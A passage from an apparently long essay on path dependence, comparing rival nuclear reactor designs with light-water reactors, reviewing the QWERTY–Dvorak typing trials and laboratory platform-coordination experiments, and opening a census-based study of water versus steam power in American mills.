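A fast reactor has no moderator, and water would slow its neutrons, so it needs another coolant. Every demonstration breeder up to 2010 used liquid sodium (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, 2010). Sodium boils at 883°C, well above the reactor's operating temperature, so it can stay at low pressure and keep covering the fuel if a pipe breaks. But it burns in air and reacts violently with water, and only a thin metal wall separates it from the water in the steam generators. Rickover tried a sodium-cooled reactor in an early submarine and concluded in 1956 that such reactors were "expensive to build, complex to operate, susceptible to prolonged shutdown".

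Later operators had much the same experience. Japan's 280-megawatt Monju first supplied electricity in August 1995 and stopped that December, when sodium leaked and caught fire. It restarted in May 2010 and stopped again three months later, after a fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel. In September 2016, Japan's cabinet gave up on restarting it, The Ecologist reported. By then, Monju had cost about a trillion yen and run for about 250 days.

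Superphénix lost about 25 months to technical problems, but it spent about 66 months waiting for permits and for legal and political disputes to end. The whole project cost 65 billion francs, or about $14 billion in 2007 money.

Russia's 600-megawatt BN-600 has the best record of any fast reactor. It has run since 1980 with an average load factor of about 74 percent, close to the 73 percent that Cowan reported for heavy-water reactors up to 1987. BN-600 had 27 sodium leaks by the late 1990s, 14 of which caused fires, but its steam generators consist of separate sections, so operators could isolate a faulty one and keep the rest running. A larger sister plant, BN-800, entered commercial service in 2016. The physicist Thomas Cochran, quoted in The Ecologist, lists Russia among the countries whose fast-reactor programmes failed. That is fair if success means selling reactors that compete with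 light water, but BN-600 shows that a sodium-cooled plant can run reliably for decades.

Cost is the larger obstacle. Cochran and colleagues found that demonstration breeders typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as water-cooled reactors of similar size. They accept that building many would narrow the gap, but say hardly anyone expects it to fall below 25 percent, or about $1,000 per kilowatt. If capital costs 10 percent a year and the plant runs 90 percent of the time, that extra $1,000 adds 1.3 cents to each kilowatt-hour. The uranium in a light-water reactor's fuel adds only 0.3 cents when uranium costs $130 a kilogram. Even with free fuel, a breeder would therefore match the light-water reactor's cost only if uranium reached roughly $550 a kilogram, and between 1970 and 2010 the price was usually below $50.

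The panel that published these figures consists of arms-control experts, who have reason to dislike reactors that run on plutonium. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote its chapter on Russia, did not share the overview's pessimism about breeders. But the main economic argument depends on the price of uranium, which anyone can check. Engineers wanted breeders because they expected uranium to run short. By 2010 the world had about a tenth of the nuclear capacity that forecasters had projected in the early 1970s, and prospectors had found far more uranium than expected.

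Lack of money cannot explain the breeders' poor record. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, by Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, reports that fast reactors took a large share of American civilian nuclear research until the early 1980s. The Soviet Union and Russia spent about $12 billion on them. The World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors* reports about 20 such reactors and over 400 reactor-years of operation. This is far less experience than light-water reactors have had, but more than enough to reveal any large hidden advantage.

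India has continued to develop breeder reactors, and its 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reached criticality on 6 April 2026. Construction began in 2004 with startup planned for 2010, and the estimated cost has risen from 3,492 to 8,181 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), according to IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026). India has shown that it can build the reactor, but the plant has no operating record yet.

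### High-temperature gas reactors

A high-temperature gas reactor uses graphite as its moderator and helium as its coolant. Its fuel is uranium grains smaller than a millimetre, with ceramic coatings that hold in the radioactive products at up to about 1,600°C. The gas leaves the core at 750°C or more, compared with about 325°C for the water in a pressurised-water reactor. The plant can therefore turn more of its heat into electricity or sell hot steam to factories.

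The 330-megawatt Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado first supplied power in 1976 and closed in 1989, with a lifetime load factor of about 15 percent. *Fort Saint Vrain Gas Cooled Reactor Operational Experience* (Copinger and Moses 2004), a review for American regulators, describes repeated leaks of water into the core from the bearings of the machines that circulated the helium. The fuel performed well. General Atomic, the builder, had sold several larger reactors of the type, but its customers cancelled in the mid-1970s, before Fort St. Vrain had produced any electricity.

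Germany's THTR-300 had a different layout, with fuel in balls that operators could add and remove while the reactor ran. It first supplied power in 1985 and closed in 1989 after the equivalent of 423 days at full power. It had cost about 4 billion marks, compared with a first estimate of 690 million. Balls broke more often than the designers had expected, and in May 1986, days after the Chernobyl accident, a jam in the feeding system led to a small release of radioactive dust, which the operator was slow to admit.

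Chinese engineers took up the German design, making it one of the few neglected designs that a second country has spent heavily to test. Their demonstration plant at Shidaowan has two small reactors that drive one 210-megawatt turbine. Construction began in 2012, and commercial operation began in December 2023, about six years late. Earlier that year, the engineers cut off the cooling to each reactor while it was producing 200 megawatts of heat. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *Loss-of-cooling tests to verify inherent safety feature* that both reactors cooled down by themselves, without emergency pumps or any action by the operators.

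Most large light-water reactors could not pass that test. Westinghouse's AP1000, a 1,100-megawatt pressurised-water reactor now running in China and the United States, is designed to cool itself for about 72 hours without pumps or operators, but it relies on a store of water to do so. On this measure, supporters of gas reactors were right that a safer type was possible, though light-water reactors have since narrowed the gap. The Chinese result also depends on size, as each Shidaowan reactor produces less than a tenth of the heat of a standard pressurised-water reactor. A small core sheds its heat easily but gives the owner less electricity to sell for each building, crew and licence. In 2024 the Chinese government approved a larger successor at Xuwei, which will stand beside two pressurised-water reactors and supply steam to chemical works.

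The argument that a rival suffered from a lack of practice is strongest for the high-temperature gas reactor. The main trouble at Fort St. Vrain, the American plant, was a bearing. Builders usually fix that kind of fault in the second or third plant, but neither the American nor the German builder got to make those later plants.

### Molten-salt reactors

In a molten-salt reactor, the fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid salt that flows through the core. Engineers can add fuel and remove waste while the reactor runs, and the salt stays at low pressure. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small one from 1965 to 1969. It produced up to about 8 megawatts of heat and no electricity, and it ran for the equivalent of about 13,000 hours at full power, a good record for an experiment. Inspectors later found fine cracks in the metal that had touched the salt.

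The Atomic Energy Commission stopped work on the molten-salt reactor in the 1970s. H. G. MacPherson, who had directed the work, argued in *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (1985) that support was too concentrated in one laboratory and that the fast breeder had started earlier, with contractors in many states. MacPherson had a stake in the project, but the sequence of events fits his account. This is the clearest case of officials dropping a reactor before anyone knew whether it was any good.

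The next molten-salt reactor to run was China's TMSR-LF1, in the Gobi desert. It reached criticality in October 2023 and its full power of 2 megawatts of heat in June 2024, and its operators then added thorium, a metal that the reactor can turn into fuel. It is smaller than the Oak Ridge reactor and, like it, makes no electricity. After sixty years, nobody knows what a commercial molten-salt reactor would cost or how long its metal parts would last.

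### Heavy-water reactors

Heavy water was the strongest rival in Cowan's figures, and it has far more operating experience than the other rivals. Its record after 1987 is mixed. In 1997 Ontario Hydro's outside reviewers rated its nuclear operations as minimally acceptable, and the company decided to close seven of its nineteen working reactors. Two of them never reopened. The design also needs a major rebuild after 25 to 30 years, because neutrons stretch the pressure tubes and make them brittle. Rebuilding two units at Bruce in Ontario, which returned to service in 2012, cost about C$4.8 billion, against an estimate of C$2.75 billion.

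Refuelling without a shutdown allowed some heavy-water reactors to run longer than light-water reactors, which have to stop for fuel every 12 to 24 months. Kaiga 1 in India ran for 962 days without stopping, and Darlington 1 in Ontario broke that record with 1,106 days in 2021.

Buyers who knew both heavy-water and light-water reactors have mostly moved to light water. South Korea's state utility built four CANDU heavy-water reactors alongside its pressurised-water reactors, then built only pressurised-water ones. China has run two CANDU reactors since the early 2000s and did not order more. Ontario's power company chose an American boiling-water design, the BWRX-300, for its next plant at Darlington. These choices are better evidence than the early American orders because the buyers had operating results, but by then light water also had more suppliers and a larger pool of trained staff.

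India is the exception. After its 1974 bomb test, other countries restricted its access to enriched uranium and foreign reactors, so it developed the Canadian design on its own. Its fourth 700-megawatt heavy-water unit, Rajasthan 8, reached criticality on 30 November 2026 (World Nuclear News, *First criticality for Indian plant*, 2026). At the same site, a Canadian reactor from 1981 is still running, while another Canadian reactor has not run since 2004.

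### Whether experience made light water better

Light-water reactors improved in operation. The average load factor of American reactors rose from 56 percent in 1980 to 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and it has been around 90 percent or higher since. The ten-point lead that heavy-water reactors held in Cowan's averages had disappeared within about a decade.

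Not all of the light-water reactor's later improvement came from learning about the design. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, studied the sale of almost half of American reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. They found that deregulation and consolidation under fewer owners were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly because shutdowns became rarer and shorter. The same change of ownership might also have improved a fleet of gas-cooled reactors.

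Construction costs, however, rose during the French nuclear programme. Arnulf Grubler's *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) found that the real cost per kilowatt more than tripled, although France had one buyer, one builder and standard designs. Grubler called this "negative learning". He had to infer each reactor's cost from EDF's yearly investment. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque later used actual costs that France's national audit office had published in 2012, and found a much milder rise.

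*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collects the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. The overnight cost excludes interest, as if the plant were built in one night.

| Reactors | Change in real cost per kilowatt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States, begun 1967–72 and finished before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident | Up 187% (23% a year) | Lovering and colleagues |
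| France, pressurised-water, 1974 to the 1990s | Up about 245% | Grubler |
| France, pressurised-water, Fessenheim to Chooz | Up about 93% | French audit office |
| South Korea, 1971–2008 | Down about 50% | Lovering and colleagues |

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight cost leaves out the cost of delay. If the owner pays in equal yearly instalments and borrows at 10 percent, interest adds 22 percent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 59 percent to one that takes ten. Koomey and colleagues also doubted the Korean figures, which came from the industry and had no independent audit. Lovering and colleagues answered that interest rates and delays vary between countries for reasons unrelated to the reactor, so overnight cost is the better guide to what a design costs to build. The total cost matters to a utility, which pays the interest, but a historian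 comparing designs needs to separate the cost of the reactor from the cost of financing it.

Neither measure supports the idea that costs fall automatically as an industry builds more reactors. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that later American plants of a given design cost more than the first ones. Over half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 came from expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering services and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of the increase.

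Experience may still have helped while other forces pushed costs up faster. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, analysed French and American reactors together and found that experience reduced costs only when the same engineering firm had built the same model before. This fits Pickering's four units and Korea's repeated designs. It also weakens the case for lock-in through construction costs. If experience helps only the same firm building the same model, Westinghouse's hundredth reactor does little to help a newcomer build a light-water plant, and a firm that kept building some other design could learn just as fast. Light water's lasting lead probably comes more from fuel supply, trained operators and regulators who know the design than from construction experience.

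### Projects in progress in December 2026

The United States is now trying several of the old rivals at once. The largest is Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled fast reactor in Wyoming from TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded. TerraPower has a construction permit and announced the official start of construction in April 2026. The lead contractor is leaving, and TerraPower will seek new bids for the main contract (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). The company still promises power in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026). So far TerraPower has shown that it can license the design, raise the money and dig the foundations.

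Kairos Power is building Hermes 1 at Oak Ridge. It combines the solid, coated fuel of a gas reactor with a molten-salt coolant. An electrically heated prototype without nuclear fuel pumped hot salt for more than 2,000 hours, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026). Hermes 1 will not produce electricity, but Hermes 2, on which work began in April 2026, is meant to.

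X-energy's Xe-100 is an 80-megawatt gas reactor with a core of fuel balls, like the German and Chinese reactors. In November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of four at a Texas chemical plant owned by Dow, the first permit for this type in nearly sixty years. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow has not decided whether to build and would start the reactors in the early 2030s at the earliest. They would also need a separate operating licence. Dow wants high-temperature steam as well as power, and its existing plant is close to wearing out. Its unusual needs and small sunk cost make it the kind of buyer most likely to choose a rival to the light-water reactor.

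Four very small American reactors reached criticality in June and early July 2026, under a federal programme that aimed for three by 4 July. One is a test version of a sodium-cooled design from Aalo Atomics. It ran at zero power, meaning that it produced almost no heat, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). The run confirmed the physics of the core, which nobody seriously doubted, but did not test the cooling system, where sodium reactors have usually failed. Aalo promises a 10-megawatt plant in 2027.

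Regulators do not seem to be holding rival designs back now. The review of the Xe-100 took 18 months, compared with 14 for the BWRX-300, a light-water reactor for a site in Tennessee, according to NRC (2026). That gap is small, given that the agency had never approved a reactor of the Xe-100's type.

### What a fair comparison would need

The rivals' plants were mostly first or second attempts, and recent first plants of new light-water designs have also gone badly. EDF began building Flamanville 3, the first French plant of a new pressurised-water design, in 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024, at about four times the original cost estimate. The cost of India's breeder rose by a factor of 2.3. A fair comparison would match plants by how many of the same design had been built before them.

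The number of plants that must be built before a rival becomes cheaper than light water depends heavily on how quickly its cost falls with experience. Suppose the rival's first plant costs twice as much as a light-water plant, whose cost stays constant. If the rival's cost falls by 20 percent each time the number built doubles, its ninth plant is cheaper than a light-water plant, and the extra cost of the first eight equals the cost of about 2.7 light-water plants. If it falls by 10 percent per doubling, the rival catches up only at the 96th plant, and the extra cost equals that of about 16 light-water plants. A government might pay the smaller extra cost, but probably not the larger one. The French and American records give little reason to expect even a 10 percent fall, though the Korean record shows that a steady programme can bring costs down.

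The comparison should also hold the country, owner and regulator constant, because the Ontario and American records changed so much when management changed. It should cover decades, to include repairs like the replacement of CANDU's tubes, and it should count government-funded research on both sides, including the Navy's.

India comes closest to meeting these conditions. One state company operates the new 700-megawatt heavy-water reactors and, at Kudankulam in the south, two 1,000-megawatt Russian pressurised-water reactors. More of both types are under construction. The match is imperfect because the heavy-water design is India's own and the light-water plants are imports. But within ten or fifteen years, the company's accounts should allow a better comparison of the two designs than any Cowan had in 1990.

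## Controlled experiments: keyboards and laboratory markets

Comparing two reactor designs fairly takes decades, but researchers can compare two keyboards in a few months by timing a few dozen typists. The US government ran such trials in the 1940s and 1950s, and the dispute over QWERTY is largely about how well it ran them. Economists have since built small markets in laboratories, where they decide in advance which product is better and then watch whether people end up with it.

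### David's account of QWERTY

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's letters sat on metal arms called typebars, which struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight. Typebars that followed each other too quickly could jam. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jams, and mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over production in 1873, finished the layout. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the top row ended up with all the letters of TYPE WRITER so that salesmen could type the name quickly.

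Few people were committed to QWERTY at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam. Several of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

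David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Employers wanted machines that suited trained typists, and learners wanted the layout that most employers had. Fitting different keys to a machine was getting cheaper while retraining typists was getting more expensive, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, because typists could take the new skill to another firm. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early and on "the wrong system".

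The account of how QWERTY spread could be true even if QWERTY were an excellent layout. To show that QWERTY was the wrong layout, David relied mainly on the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, which puts the most common letters on the home row. He cited US Navy experiments in which the extra output from Dvorak's layout covered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

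### The Navy's trial and Strong's trial

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the records of the typing trials and found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy's 1944 report covered 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout. A supplement, listed with the original in This is True's *U.S. Navy Report on Dvorak*, compared them with typists given more QWERTY training. In 1956 Earle Strong ran a second trial for the General Services Administration, which buys the federal government's office equipment.

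| Trial | Typists | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, Dvorak | 14 | 83 hours on average | From 32 to 56 words a minute |
| Navy, QWERTY | 18 | 158 hours on average | From 29 to 37 words a minute |
| Strong, Dvorak | 10 | Four hours a day | Over 25 days to regain their old speed |
| Strong, QWERTY | 10 | Parallel course after the Dvorak group had caught up | Improved faster than the Dvorak group |

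The Navy's figures roughly support David's ten days. A typist who goes from 32 to 56 words a minute can do in eight hours what used to take 14, saving six hours a day. If the 83 hours of training produced no useful work, the typist would make up the loss in about 14 working days.

Liebowitz and Margolis had several objections to the trial. The Navy considered 50 words a minute competent, so both groups began as poor typists who might have improved quickly under any good instruction. The report did not explain how the Navy had chosen the typists, or whether the two groups had similar aptitude. The Dvorak group worked on newly overhauled machines. And Dvorak, who held the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies.

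The Navy also measured the two groups' progress differently. For the Dvorak group, it compared each typist's first and last tests. Three typists in the QWERTY group had initially scored zero, so for that group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which understates progress. A typist who improved evenly from 20 to 40 words a minute over 20 tests would show a gain of 20 by the first method and about 17 by the second. That bias alone is too small to explain why the Dvorak group gained 24 words a minute and the QWERTY group gained 8, so the doubts about who was in each group matter more.

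Strong concluded that retraining would never repay its cost. The trial had a proper comparison group, but each group had only ten people. Dvorak's supporters have complained that Strong had opposed new keyboards before the trial began, and that nobody else could check the raw data. The comparison in the second phase was also uneven, because the Dvorak typists had just finished more than 100 hours of intensive practice, while the QWERTY typists were starting a course, when gains come easily.

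Both trials measured what happens when working typists change keyboards. They cannot show which layout is better for beginners, because neither trial randomly assigned beginners to the two layouts.

### How much the layout matters

*The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited* reports a more direct measurement. Eight experienced QWERTY typists, with speeds from 45 to 81 words a minute, typed common pairs of letters on both keyboards and were 4.0 percent faster on Dvorak's. Testing the same people on both layouts avoids mismatched groups, but eight typists is a small sample and pairs of letters are not ordinary text. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a computer simulation of expert typing, by the psychologists Donald Norman and David Rumelhart, in which Dvorak's layout was about 5 percent faster than QWERTY and alphabetical layouts were 2 to 9 percent slower.

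A 4 percent advantage saves a typist about a third of an hour in an eight-hour day. Someone who spent 100 hours retraining, less than Strong's typists needed, would have to type full-time for about 312 working days to recover that time. A person who types one hour a day would need about ten years. On these figures, it makes sense for trained typists to stay with QWERTY.

A beginner has no old skill to lose, so even a 4 percent gain might be worthwhile. Early on, a beginner would have struggled to find an employer with a Dvorak machine. That obstacle had largely disappeared by the 1980s, when the Apple IIc computer had a switch that converted its keyboard to the Dvorak layout, but David already suspected that few people would use it. QWERTY's survival is therefore probably a case of path dependence with a small loss or none.

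David replied in 1999, after *The Economist* had presented Liebowitz and Margolis's case in a feature called "The Myth of QWERTY". He argued, mainly on theoretical grounds, that faults in a historical example do not refute the economic reasons why separate buyers can fail to reach the best common standard. Bozzo (2009), an economist writing on the Angry Bear blog, similarly argues that the trials show Dvorak's layout is not much better than QWERTY, but do not show that QWERTY's early lead was irrelevant. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it abandons the claim that made the example famous. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still blame David's article for entrenching popular misconceptions about the keyboard.

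Dvorak's keyboard is also the wrong comparison for judging the decisions of the 1890s, because it did not exist until about 1932. The alternative then was the Ideal keyboard, which none of these trials tested.

### A market where the better product always won

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan avoided the dispute over which design was better by designing both themselves. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), players chose between two platforms, meeting places such as auction sites that become more useful as more people join. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, 80 people took part in groups of four, each with two players of each of two types, like buyers and sellers. A player earned more when players of the other type chose the same platform, and less when the other player of the same type did.

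For the first five periods, only one platform was open, usually the worse one. For the next ten, everyone could choose between the two without seeing the others' choices. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) reprints the payoffs. The following are the net earnings per period, after subtracting the fee for using each platform.

| Player's situation | Game 1: better platform (fee 2) | Game 1: worse platform (fee 5) | Game 2: better platform (fee 3) | Game 2: worse platform (fee 2) |
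|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four players on it | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Alone on it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| With both players of the other type, but not the player of the same type | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

If all four players are on the worse platform in Game 1, a player who leaves alone gets 1 instead of 7. Staying is therefore a stable outcome, even though all four would get 9 if they moved together.

The 80 players formed 20 groups at a time and played three rounds, regrouping each time, for a total of 60 markets. All 60 ended up on a single platform, always the better one. When the better platform arrived later and charged more, it took four periods to reach 90 percent of players. When the better platform opened first, the worse one attracted some players for two periods and then lost them. "Somehow, the market always manages to solve the QWERTY problem," Hossain and Morgan wrote in a summary that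 Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) reproduces.

The payoffs made the problem easy to solve. Heggedal and Helland's calculations imply that a player in Game 1 should choose the better platform if each of the others has more than about a 37 percent chance of choosing it. In Game 2 the figure is about 44 percent. Someone who expects the others to choose by tossing a coin should therefore choose the better platform in both games. A failed attempt also lost the player little. A player who moved alone in Game 1 lost 6 in that period, but if the other three followed in the next, the player gained 2 in each of the remaining nine periods.

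Bozzo argued that the experiment did not test Arthur's and David's theory, because payoffs depended only on the current period, not on past adoptions, and the same four people chose every time instead of arriving in random order. Bozzo is right about both differences, but wrong to suggest that the game has only one stable outcome, since everyone staying on the worse platform is also stable. The experiment was a reasonable test of whether four people can coordinate a move to a better platform.

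Arthur's own model would be easy to run in a laboratory, but the result would depend almost entirely on how far people think ahead. If each player took the higher immediate payoff, the worse design would win as often as the model predicts, which is 30 percent of the time in the worked example with two types of buyer. It would be more interesting to see whether players wait, or pay others to go first, as Liebowitz and Margolis think real buyers and owners do.

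### Changing one payoff

Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students and got nearly the same result with the original payoffs. They then raised the payoff for a player who, like the only shop in a town, was on the worse platform with both players of the other type but without the rival of the same type. This payoff rose from 8 to 19 in Game 1 and from 9 to 20 in Game 2. The change should have made no difference, because it did not change any player's best response to any combination of the others' choices.

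| Which platform opened first | Better platform's share, original payoffs | Better platform's share, one payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| The worse one, with the higher fee | 93% | 24% |
| The worse one, with the lower fee | 98% | 33% |
| The better one | 99% | 51% |

(Averages for the final round, leaving out the five periods with only one platform.)

Players seem to have repeated choices that had paid well before. Those who had once earned 19 on the worse platform returned to it, which kept the group from gathering on the better one. Opening first also helped. In Game 1 with the raised payoff, the better platform did about half as well when it opened second as when it opened first.

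These markets did not lock in to the worse platform, however. In the final round, 27 percent of players with the raised payoff changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4 percent of players with the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say these failures are not QWERTY outcomes, because nobody settled on a platform. An observer who looked only at market shares could easily have mistaken this confusion for lock-in.

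### Groups that settle on a worse option

Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, again found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when one was plainly better. But Heggedal and Helland point out that, in those data, the better platform's share stayed at around 50 to 60 percent when the worse one was the safer choice.

Keser, Suleymanova and Wey (2012), in *Technology adoption in markets with network effects*, studied this conflict between payoff and risk using critical mass, the smallest share of users that makes a technology the best choice for everyone else. Suppose ten people choose between two technologies. A is worth 6 to a lone user plus 0.4 for each other user, and B is worth 1 plus 1.2 for each other user. If everyone chooses B, each gets 11.8, compared with 9.6 if everyone chooses A. But a person does better with B only if at least six of the other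 nine choose it, and does better with A if at least four choose A. A cautious person would choose A, which is worth at least 6 whatever the others do. The study found that both the higher payoff and the lower risk influenced people's choices.

The clearest failures come from coordination games that John Van Huyck ran with Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil around 1990. In one, each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7, but only 70 cents if all chose 1. By the tenth period, the lowest number in all seven groups was 1, and 72 percent of players were choosing it.

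Group size explains much of this. Choosing 7 pays only 10 cents if anyone else chooses 1, so it beats the guaranteed 70 cents from choosing 1 only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above one half. In a group of 15, if each of the other players is 95 percent certain to choose 7, the chance that all 14 do so is about 49 percent, and choosing 1 pays more on average. With only three others, as in Hossain and Morgan's game, the chance would be about 86 percent.

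In another of their games, players in groups of nine earned more when the group's median (middle) choice was high and when their own choice was close to it. Each group's median was the same in the last period as in the first. Groups that started in the middle of the range stayed there, although all their members would have earned more if the whole group had chosen the top. This is the kind of lock-in David described. No single player could move the median, and anyone who chose differently from it earned less.

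Whether a group escapes a worse option therefore seems to depend on how many people have to switch together, what someone loses by switching alone, and whether the worse option is safer. Hossain and Morgan's small groups faced the easiest conditions on all three.

### When the better option costs one side money

Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2023), in *Adoption of a new payment method*, studied a market in which the benefits of a new technology fall unevenly. Seven buyers and seven sellers traded in 20 successive markets. Each transaction cost both sides 0.5 with the old payment method and 0.1 with the new one. Buyers decided how much of their money to hold in the new form. Sellers, who always accepted the old method, decided whether to pay a fixed fee to accept the new one too.

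| Seller's fee | Earnings if all use the old method (buyer, seller) | Earnings if all use the new method (buyer, seller) | Trades by the new method in the first market | Trades by the new method in the last market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.5, 3.5 | 6.3, 4.7 | 58% | 99% |
| 2.8 | 3.5, 3.5 | 6.3, 3.5 | 48% | 64% |
| 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 | 6.3, 2.8 | 48% | 18% |

Even with the highest fee, the new method produced more in total for a buyer and a seller, 9.1 compared with 7. Sellers mostly abandoned it anyway, because it saved each of them 2.8 but cost 3.5. All the sessions began with similar choices and then moved in the direction the fee favoured, so the outcome was not a historical accident.

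The inefficiency was remediable in theory, because any payment between 0.7 and 2.8 from each buyer to a seller would have left both better off. Prices in the experiment were fixed, however, so buyers could not offer such a payment. Outside the laboratory, the owner of a payment network could charge buyers and subsidise sellers. A doctoral thesis, *Product adoption and pricing with network externalities*, tested Katz and Shapiro's model of competition between a technology with an owner and one without. It used two sellers and two groups of four buyers, and found only mixed support for the model.

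### Can experiments replace case histories?

The management scholars Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand argued in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence* (2010) that a single case history cannot establish path dependence. They define it as a process in which chance events, followed by self-reinforcement, lead to lock-in unless something from outside disturbs it. To prove that QWERTY's success fits this definition, a historian would have to show that the early events were accidental and that different ones would have led to a different keyboard. Because the 1890s happened only once, Vergne and Durand recommend simulations, laboratory experiments and careful modelling of what might have happened otherwise. Dylan Minor, one of Hossain's co-authors, similarly says in Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* that outside the laboratory, researchers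 get only a snapshot of a market and cannot be sure whether it is tipping or two platforms are coexisting.

Laboratory markets lack decades of sunk investment. Heggedal and Helland's sessions averaged 75 minutes, and a student who changed platform gave up nothing, whereas Strong's typists gave up years of practice. Hossain and Morgan's 60 markets are therefore weak evidence about industries where changing is expensive.

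Experimenters could include some of this expense by charging players a fee to change platforms. Suppose the fee in Game 1 were 10, and all four players were on the worse platform with ten periods left. If they moved together, each would earn 20 more over those periods, or 10 more after the fee. A player who moved first would come out 2 ahead if the others followed one period later, but would lose 6 if they followed two periods later. Without the fee, that player would have gained 12 or 4. Such a fee would probably leave some groups on the worse platform.

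Van Huyck's players got stuck even though they had no sunk investment, so a need to coordinate is enough to hold a group in place. But experimenters usually forbid players to talk, whereas firms have trade associations, contracts and years in which to negotiate.

The main thing missing from a laboratory market is uncertainty about how good each design is. The players could read every payoff from a table, whereas London's waterworks did not trust the figures for Cornish engines, and nobody had figures for a large heavy-water reactor before somebody built one. Laboratory markets can show how people coordinate on a design they know to be better, but most of the historical disputes are about whether anyone knew which design was better.

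Railways also offer a historical comparison. Builders in different countries began separately, with similar engines and the same physics, and Spain ended up with a different gauge from France. This comparison is less controlled than an experiment, but the builders were making real investments.

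## Statistical studies of mills, telephone exchanges and car patents

Railway gauges can be compared across a few dozen countries. American mills allow a much larger comparison, because census-takers in the middle of the nineteenth century asked the owners of tens of thousands of them whether they used water or steam. Economists can use these records to compare owners who faced the same choice under different conditions, and then estimate how much sooner steam would have spread if switching had been easy and how much the delay cost.

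Economists call the reasoning behind such a comparison an identification strategy. It depends on an assumption that researchers cannot fully check with the data, usually that two groups would have behaved alike except for the one difference under study. A large dataset also does not show how often industries get stuck, because even eighty thousand mill records describe a single change of design, which did eventually happen.

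### Waterwheels and steam engines in American mills

Sawmills and flour mills make a good test because they ran on water long before steam was a practical choice, and because steam mills and water mills sold the same goods to the same local customers. For *Gaining Steam*, a working paper first issued in 2024, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) transcribed all the surviving returns from the Census of Manufactures for 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. This gave them about 80,000 records of mills in 689 counties. They matched names and places by hand from one census to the next to see which mills were new, which had survived and which had changed their source of power.

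By their estimates, steam cut the cost of each extra unit of output by 9 percent compared with water power, but tripled the fixed cost of operating, which a mill paid however little it produced. A steam engine initially cost 2.4 times as much to install as water power, though it eventually became cheaper. Steam therefore suited large mills, and a small mill could sensibly choose water even when steam engines were widely available.

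New mills adopted steam far more often than old ones. At the start of the period, about 29 percent of new mills used steam, while only 8 percent of the surviving water mills had switched to it. By the end, the figures were about 47 and 12 percent. Size cannot explain why so few water mills switched, because the survivors included many of the larger ones, which had the most to gain from steam.

The quality of the local rivers might explain it, so Hornbeck and colleagues calculated each county's potential water power from modern river surveys and compared counties with similar terrain, water flow, access to markets and access to coal. A river's power is proportional to the amount of water it carries multiplied by how far it falls, so two equally hilly and equally wet counties can differ in potential if one has its water where the land is steep and the other where it is flat. The figures below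 describe a county whose potential was one standard deviation lower (the standard deviation measures how far counties typically differ from the average).

| Outcome | County with less waterpower |
|---|---|
| Water-powered mills in 1850 | 65% fewer |
| Share of mills using steam in 1850 | 8.9 points higher |
| Growth in the steam share, 1850–60 | 6.8 points more |
| Growth in the steam share, 1860–70 | 3.2 points more |
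| Growth in the number of mills, 1850–60 | 22% more |
| Rate at which new mills opened, 1850–60 | 33% higher |
| Survival rate of existing mills, 1850–60 | 24% lower |

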